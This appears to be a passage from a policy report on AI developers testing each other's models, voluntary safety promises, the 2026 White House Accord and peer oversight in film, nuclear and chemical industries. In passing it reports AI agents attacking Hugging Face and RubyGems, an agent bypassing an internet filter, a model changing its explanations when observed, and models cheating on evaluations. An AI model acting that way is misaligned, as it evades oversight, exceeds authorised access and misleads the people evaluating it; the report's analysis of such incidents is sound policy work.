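### The contract that nobody announced

The two companies later tried to formalize the arrangement. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had discussed a legally binding agreement. Executives and lawyers had worked on it early in the year, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean summary of the report. Both companies declined to comment.

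AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that the proposed terms would give each company API access to the other's commercially available models, but not to unreleased ones. Neither company would keep the other's data. The person who described the talks did not know whether the companies had signed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems.

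Other accounts differ on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Mint and Rai, 2026) describes negotiations as ongoing in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies abandoned the deal, but its source for this is a podcast that described the reasons as unknown. Mint and Rai probably misread the timing, because The Information's headline uses the past tense and the closest summaries place the talks in early 2026. Coverage up to early December reports no signed agreement.

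Even a signed agreement could not have stopped a release, because each company would have tested only models the other was already selling. Such tests can still lead a developer to repair or restrict the model, or to build the next one differently. But by then the developer has made most of its profit from launching early, and a criminal may already have used the flaw. If people can download the model, a later repair does not fix the copies they already have.

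The promise not to keep data might also have made a warning harder to use. Deleting a model's answers keeps a competitor from training on them, but it leaves the tester unable to show a court or a sceptical customer exactly what the model did. A better clause would let a neutral body hold the records. The press accounts mention neither such a clause nor a right to publish the test results.

Ehsan suspects that the fear of creating evidence makes such deals unstable. He quotes Musk as saying that if a developer released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Infobae paraphrased the same remark less clearly. The risk of liability may be why a developer's lawyers would advise against the tests, though nobody has confirmed that it ended these talks.

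Antitrust law is another possible obstacle. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit came months after the negotiations, so it cannot have ended them if they finished early in the year, but it shows that public discussion of safety can quickly lead to a claim for damages.

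The developers kept working together in less demanding ways. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and that this mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). In Kitson's report, Lehane does not promise to test unreleased models. One prominent supporter of Musk's proposal was Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, so he was recommending the tests to companies his employer has a stake in.

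By November, OpenAI had chosen independent evaluators over competitors. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will be able to study some unreleased models and their training data, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Both will have much deeper access than Anthropic would have had under the proposed contract. Anthropic appointed the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

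### August 2026: one company pauses and the other does not

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 14 August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing more work. Axios called this a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

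OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for release. In this training, a model tries tasks and the developer rewards good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, restricting its most dangerous cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

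Pressure from Anthropic can hardly explain this pause, because Anthropic had not tested Astra or warned anyone about it. Anthropic had also just announced that it intended to carry on, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to do the same.

OpenAI's own tests are a better explanation. They had produced the finding about Astra's cyber risk, and Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The tests could also support a release. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the share of misaligned results on one internal OpenAI benchmark fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. But OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes recognised when it was being observed and changed its explanations to suit the study, so the lower figure is less reassuring. A competitor testing through an API would have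 the same problem.

The Hugging Face attack came first and surely affected how seriously OpenAI took those results, even though Astra was not involved. The recent departures of senior safety staff probably added to the pressure. Government pressure was less specific. Both companies were under a voluntary federal review whose details were not public, and no agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop training.

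The difference between the companies was also smaller than it first appeared. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's example may have made these steps easier to take or to admit. But Anthropic also had its own reason to take them, since it had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

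### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again within a month of releasing Astra. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem. OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

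On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

This case comes closest to what Musk wants, because OpenAI found a danger in a finished or nearly finished model and did not release it as planned. But OpenAI's own staff found the danger. No rival had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody outside the company had publicly warned about it. The case supports Zuckerberg's view that developers sometimes restrain themselves, at least after a difficult summer, but it does not show that they would do so because a competitor told them to.

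Again, several pressures coincided. The incident of 20 September came only days before the general pause and explains it well. The internal tests explain why OpenAI shelved this model. Government attention was also much stronger than in August. A senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the industry for weeks, and the White House was about to ask the developers to sign a safety accord. A company under that scrutiny might have held back a model that it would have released a year earlier. OpenAI's reported reason was the test result, but the result alone does not show how much risk the company would have accepted without the scrutiny.

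The pause eventually ended. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan had examined a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December. The model cheated on 0.8% of attempts across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate in the comparison.

A rival's promise, rather than a warning, did influence OpenAI in September. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman said within hours that OpenAI would match him. OpenAI then signed with its four evaluators in the week that California sued it. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord, so it had at least three reasons to follow through: Amodei's example, the lawsuit and the accord.

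Amodei confirmed on 30 November that Anthropic, too, had recently pushed back its release schedule and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. The column also cites reporting that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

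When close competitors delay at the same time, each loses less by waiting. In the first invented example, the developer ignored a rival's warning because an early release was worth $300 million and the expected legal cost was only $160 million. If its main competitor were also delaying, the early release might be worth only $100 million. The warning would then be enough to make the developer wait, even if ignoring it did no harm to its reputation. But the companies have to decide separately, because an agreement to wait would give the plaintiffs in the antitrust case the evidence they are looking for.

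### Has any developer formally warned against a rival's release?

No known case fits the mechanism Musk describes, in which a company tests a rival's unreleased model, finds a danger, and tells the public that the model is not safe to release. So nobody has seen how a developer, its customers or a court would respond to such a warning.

Two cases come close, both involving statements by chief executives. In February 2025, Amodei said on the podcast *ChinaTalk* that R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests for biological weapons information, because it had no barriers against producing such information. He named a rival and cited his own company's tests. But DeepSeek had released the model the month before and anyone could download it, so withdrawing it would have achieved little. Amodei also said he did not think the model was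 dangerous yet, and he advised DeepSeek to take safety seriously. There was no sign that American liability law worried DeepSeek.

Musk issued the other warning in January 2026, when he shared a post that linked ChatGPT to several deaths and told people not to let their loved ones use it. This was blunter than anything Amodei had said, but it relied on someone else's claims rather than tests by xAI, and it concerned a product that hundreds of millions of people were already using. Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time. Altman replied the same day by bringing up deaths in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and criticising xAI's decisions about Grok. Readers learned almost nothing from the exchange about whether ChatGPT had become more dangerous. An executive considering a well-founded warning would have to expect similar treatment.

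Critics are now similarly suspicious of the industry's general warnings. David Sacks called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", arguing that large developers can afford rules that small ones cannot. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the developers' safety concerns seem genuine, but that commercial considerations matter too because cheaper models threaten their lead. If a developer warned about one named competitor, critics could point to an even more obvious motive.

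Rivals have rarely had access to one another's unreleased models, so the absence of warnings is only weak evidence that they would stay silent under Musk's plan. The 2025 cross-test is better evidence of their likely behaviour. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models would help with very dangerous requests, published the result in careful language, and left OpenAI to decide what to do.

Independent testers may be more willing to embarrass a company. In the same comparison that favoured GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan reported that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, though it also develops safety tests with Nvidia.

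| Case | Who spoke | What changed | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, February 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive, after release | No known change | Little legal pressure from the US |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, after release | xAI published a safety report six weeks after launch | Hitler scandal, press, earlier promises, EU rules |
| Cross-test, August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, about models on sale | No announced withdrawal or repair in response | Users wanted GPT-4o back |
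| Grok images, January 2026 | Mainly governments and victims | X restricted the feature in about two weeks, then tightened the restriction | National bans and investigations |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | Musk, about a product on sale | No known change | Musk's lawsuit and the families' lawsuits |
| Cross-testing contract, 2026 | Neither company in public | No signed agreement reported by December | Security incidents, possible antitrust risk |
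| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | OpenAI, about its own models | Two-week pause in some training, Astra released in September | Own tests, Hugging Face attack, staff departures |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, about its own models | Wider pause, October release shelved | Own tests, new incident, federal scrutiny |

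## Compliance studies: whether voluntary AI safety promises are kept

xAI published its missing Grok 4 report after rival researchers complained, but one case can't show how often public criticism makes a developer keep a voluntary commitment. Two projects have looked at many companies at once. Academic researchers scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has graded developers' safety practices since 2024. Both rely mainly on what the companies disclose.

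### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight safety commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but xAI was not among them. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to publicly report what their models could and could not do.

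The administration set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements arose partly because some promises, such as one to protect children, were vague.

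The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Model-weight security was the weakest category on either of the two averages the paper gives for it, 17% and 23%. The gap between them is exactly the size of one company's contribution, and the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero while the table gives it full marks.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger on the list. Companies scored highest, at 92%, on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of that half got full marks anyway.

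A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. If all 16 companies had protected their model weights perfectly but only four had explained how, the average for that category would have been 25%. Companies also have a good reason to withhold security details, which could help a thief. The scores can also be too high, because the researchers could not check whether companies did what their documents claimed.

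It is also unclear whether the promises changed what the companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Their study scored the companies only once, so it cannot show whether a poor score led any of them to improve. After Trump won the 2024 election, journalists asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to Biden, and only a handful said publicly that they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

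### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is better suited to that question because the institute has published several editions. The institute wants the grades to create "reputational pressure" on developers to meet higher standards.

 The aim appears in a two-page summary from the Future of Life Institute, which argues that competition may otherwise reward profit over safety.

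For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six categories covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the categories that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six category grades, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

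| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The institute is not a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a statement it organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research in 2015, but his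 company xAI still received an F.

These leanings probably make the grades harsher, but they matter less for comparisons between companies. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safety controls.

The Index also includes the most recent detailed review of the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers each developer tests for and how it will respond. SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of these frameworks, provided the indicators and some of the evidence, and the institute's experts gave the grades. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

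The reviewers' main complaint was that the frameworks have little force. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking failed safety tests to release decisions. This fits xAI's release of a coding model that had failed the company's own honesty threshold.

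### Whether companies improved after being graded

In the first edition of its safety assessment, published in 2024, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C, Meta a failing grade, and the other four companies a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Hardin (2025), announcing the summer 2025 edition for the institute, described the progress as incremental. By July 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a C and Meta a D+.

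The latest edition is less encouraging. Of the eight companies the institute graded both times, only Meta improved, while four got worse and three stayed the same. Some of these changes mean little. OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of keeping its C+, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, to one of the six categories. If the new indicators lowered a company's mark in that category by a whole letter, its overall score would fall by 0.17 points. That could easily explain OpenAI's lower grade but not xAI's, since xAI's score fell by at least 0.35.

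Even the earlier improvements may have had other causes. Developers were preparing for new rules in the European Union, California and New York, and several published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. There are also no similar but ungraded companies to compare them with.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He cited the number of companies that answer it as evidence that they care. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the previous edition too, so participation did not rise. xAI had answered before but did not in 2026. Developers have a reason to answer if they care about their grade, but they can ignore the survey if they expect a bad one.

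### Promises that companies rewrote

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when their models approach certain danger levels. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain stronger than the other developer's.

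OpenAI is right that withholding a dangerous ability from one model protects the public less if criminals can already get it from another. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for a more careful one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different part of the revision, saying the company had quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training for particular tasks.

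Anthropic made a bigger change. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. It dropped that promise in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such a promise alone while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to restore the old promise.

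Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company, but it means that competition had made the promise too hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a joint slowdown. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would take part only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither offered to stop first, and if every developer waits for the others, nobody stops, even if all would prefer a joint pause.

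However, the wording of a promise does not perfectly predict behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some risky training in August 2026, even though they had already weakened their commitments. Anthropic also kept its reputation with the graders after the change, retaining its C+ and its place at the top of the Index.

### How the freedom to revise weakens enforcement

Suppose an early release is worth $100 million to a developer. Breaking a safety promise would cost it $300 million in lawsuits and lost business, but rewriting the promise beforehand would cost only $20 million in bad publicity. The developer will rewrite the promise and release the model. In general, a promise prevents a release only if

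*B* < min(*K*, *V*),

where *B* is the value of releasing now, *K* is the cost of breaking the promise and *V* is the cost of revising it. Raising the penalty for breaking a promise from $300 million to $3 billion would make no difference here, because the developer would still take the $20 million option.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a framework is no longer entirely voluntary. But developers can still revise their promises fairly easily, because the law lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

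Openly withdrawing a promise before a release also protects a developer from most deception claims. If the original promise allowed for exceptions, as OpenAI's did, the developer may not need to withdraw it. A plaintiff would have to show that the developer never intended to keep the promise, or that it continued to advertise it after abandoning it.

The old version could still help someone who sues for negligence. American courts generally let juries consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what was reasonable, though not as conclusive evidence. If a developer relaxed a rule a week before releasing a model that would have failed it, the hospital in the earlier example could raise the timing in front of the jury. The developer would have a better answer if it had made the change months earlier and explained it publicly.

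Customers and journalists find it harder to judge a revised policy than a broken promise. Anyone can understand that a company didn't do what it said it would. To judge a revision, they have to compare two long documents and decide whether the company's reasons are honest. Some revisions are made for honest reasons. Safety tests go out of date, and a company that could never change its policy would have to keep using them.

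OpenAI's clause could even make a rival's warning counterproductive. Suppose Anthropic warns that a new xAI model is dangerous and lacks adequate safeguards, and xAI releases it anyway. The warning would then help OpenAI show that a competitor had released a high-risk system, which OpenAI must show before it can relax its own requirements.

Developers could make their promises harder to escape by agreeing that a revision takes effect only after, say, six months, and never applies to a model already in testing. They could still correct bad rules, but they couldn't change a rule just to release a particular model. But a company worried about a competitor's next launch would be reluctant to agree.

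### The White House Accord

The most recent set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Musk. The one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, contains four main commitments. Each company promises to:

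- monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes what they find.

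The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe to release. The four commitments give the auditor no power to stop a release or warn the public. Each company finds its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single way of testing. Two auditors could therefore apply quite different standards to similar models.

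The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) confirms that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that turning the commitments into law may make sense over time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic cited in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. AP also reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the accord.

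Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. The accord does only a little better than the 2023 promises. An outside auditor is an improvement, because the Biden administration's list included no check on whether companies kept their promises. But the auditors report to the company's board, and the four commitments do not require anyone to publish the reports. If a company failed its audit and kept quiet, its customers and investors would not know to react.

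*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes a meeting on 3 December between administration officials and all six companies. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. OpenAI and Anthropic had already appointed outside evaluators, but for the group as a whole these commitments were still plans.

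The deadlines make the accord somewhat easier to enforce through reputation, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is much harder to prove that a company's controls are not "robust", the word the accord uses. A false claim to have hired an auditor could also support a deception case, though missing a target probably wouldn't be enough for one.

Neither the four commitments nor the dates set in December provide a way to settle disputes between signatories. The companies agreed to meet to develop common standards, and a developer could raise a concern about a rival's model at those meetings, but nobody would have to answer it and no panel would decide who was right. The commitments do not require cross-testing either, although Musk signed the accord two weeks after promoting the idea at the All-In Summit. If Anthropic thought that an xAI model was too dangerous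 to release, it would still have to choose between telling xAI privately and warning the public at its own risk, as it would have before the accord.

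## Comparisons: industries in which competitors police one another

The White House Accord gave developers no way to settle a dispute over whether a rival's model is too dangerous to release. The film, nuclear power, chemical and advertising industries have each set up a system for judging competitors' conduct. The systems differ in who judges, what the public finds out, who penalizes a company that is judged unfavorably, and what the government can do if the system fails.

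### Film ratings

In 李's transcript, Musk says that having competitors grade each other's work and raise the alarm has gone well in films and video games, and that Hollywood adopted ratings to keep government censors away. He is right about the censors, but American studios do not rate each other's films.

A board of parents rates films for the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade association. Under the association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), raters may have no other tie to the entertainment industry and must have children aged between 5 and 15 when they join. They can serve for up to seven years, and most stay anonymous so that film-makers can't lobby them. After a screening, each rater votes privately before the group discusses the film. The studios pay for the system through fees, and the association's chairman appoints the head of the board, but the studios take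 no part in rating films.

Competitors take part in film ratings only on appeal. The appeals board consists mainly of people from cinemas and distributors, and it can overturn a rating only if two thirds of its members find the rating "clearly erroneous". Film-makers appealed five of the 563 ratings issued in 2017 and won once, according to the Motion Picture Association of America's *G is for Golden* (2018).

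Cinemas enforce the ratings by turning away children under 17 who try to see an R-rated film without an adult. The Classification and Rating Administration, which runs the system, calls theatre owners an "integral part" of enforcing it. The association's member studios must submit every film they release in American cinemas for a rating, but other companies may release films unrated.

Enforcement improved under political pressure. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, some legislators wanted compulsory ratings, and cinema owners agreed to ask young people for photo identification. The FTC began sending teenagers to test the cinemas, and they managed to buy tickets for R-rated films 46% of the time in 2000. The rate was still 24% in 2013, even though checking a teenager's age is much easier than checking an AI model.

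The studios had good reason to fear censorship. Chicago's police began vetting films in 1907, and by 1926 seven states and more than 100 cities had set up boards that could ban or cut them. The Supreme Court gave films free-speech protection in 1952. But in April 1968 it ruled in *Ginsberg v. New York* that a state could stop shops from selling minors material that adults were free to buy, so states might well have set their own age limits for films. The industry introduced its ratings that November.

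Hollywood's earlier system looked more like Musk's plan. From 1934, members of the studios' trade association needed a certificate before releasing a film, and risked a $25,000 fine without one. Joseph Breen, who enforced the Production Code, used a rule against offending other countries to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War. The system lost its force once studios found they could make money without following it. *Some Like It Hot* broke many of the rules and was one of the biggest hits of 1959. If a developer released a model over its rivals' objections and the model sold well, other developers would probably draw the same conclusion.

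Modern film ratings are a poor guide to deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, because raters normally describe a film and leave the decision to the viewer. Even an NC-17 rating, the most restrictive, only keeps children out. A parent can protect a child by choosing another film, but a hospital can't protect itself from an attacker's AI model by choosing a different model for its own staff. In the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026), 91% of parents said the ratings helped them choose films. This is encouraging evidence that ratings inform customers, but it comes from the organisation that runs them and has no bearing on harm to strangers.

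Raters also see the whole film, and audiences see the same one. But no tester can see everything an AI model might do, and its developer can change the model after the test. One film rule would still be useful for AI: a rating applies only to the version the raters watched, and they may keep a copy to check that cinemas show it.

The closest equivalent of cinemas would be the cloud companies that host models for business customers. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft each refused to host a model that had not had an outside review, its developer would lose many customers. But all three develop models themselves or own shares in companies that do, and an agreement among them to refuse a rival's model would create antitrust problems. A developer with enough servers could also host its models itself.

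### Nuclear operators and Peach Bottom

The nuclear industry gives peers a much larger role. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include people from other operators, watch the staff at work and report confidentially to the plant's chief executive. In the 1980s they rated plants from 1, the best, to 5. At a private annual meeting, INPO also showed chief executives how their plants ranked, so a poor rating was embarrassing even though no customer saw it.

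In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of this system, Rees considers it surprisingly successful. But peers could still find it hard to get a utility to do what they wanted, as they did at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter of 11 January 1988, which the utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

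After an inspection in December 1984, INPO told the company's two top executives that performance at the plant was declining. A year later its inspectors found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant the worst rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive, visited him, and sent a team back to check on progress. The rating improved to 4 in late 1986, but many of the old problems remained and Pate found the managers defensive. The NRC had also criticised the plant, and the NRC's chairman had met the chief executive privately to express concern.

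People working inside the plant finally caused the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to help make the control-room staff more professional, and the operators resented them. When the engineers' complaints to managers achieved nothing, the engineers went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on shift.

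Even then, the company resisted its peers' advice. At the chief executive's request, INPO assembled a panel of five people from the industry, who told senior managers that they were failing to accept responsibility. INPO gave the plant the worst rating again in September. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was raising these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, managers at first refused to let INPO read their internal investigation, but they gave in after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. In the interviews, someone alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

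Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to a committee of the company's board. He blamed senior management, called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and recommended bringing in managers from outside. He also asked the company to send the letter to the plant's co-owners, its insurer and senior NRC officials. When Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that the company's leaders had failed to fix the problems. Austin and the chief executive left in 1988, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

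Since 1984, the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, had required Philadelphia Electric to share INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover. It was a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covered, so they would all bear part of the cost of a large accident. Pate did not mention any threat to cancel the policy, but he clearly wanted the people who would pay for an accident to know how badly the company had run the plant.

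It is hard to tell how much Pate's letter added to the pressure, since the NRC had shut the plant nine months earlier and had already rejected the company's claim that the plant's staff were the main problem. INPO probably helped most by explaining in detail why replacing a few operators wouldn't be enough. But it had no power to close the plant, and it had warned the company confidentially for more than two years before the shutdown without getting the problems fixed.

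*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises Rees's explanation for the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Most American utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials approved. An engineer from another utility who criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant could not win its customers for his own employer, so he had little reason to exaggerate, and the plant's owner had less reason to hide its methods from him. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and lose sales when they delay a release.

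A developer could still copy part of the system by giving its outside evaluators the right to take an ignored warning to its board, its insurers and its largest customers. The White House Accord provides only for reports to the board. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the NRC to approach, since no federal agency has licensing power to withdraw an unsafe model.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a gentler approach in 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The industry's reputation had fallen sharply in the 1980s, particularly after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful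 company suffered for its competitors' accidents.

Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but the association did not tell them how far to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their study. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

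King and Lenox tested the programme with official data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each plant, they added up the releases of 246 chemicals and gave more weight to the more toxic ones. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of that size and type in the same year. A plant's score was, before they put it on a common scale,

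*RE* = *E* − *E*\*,

where *E* is its actual emissions and *E*\* the expected amount. A positive score means a plant was dirtier than similar ones.

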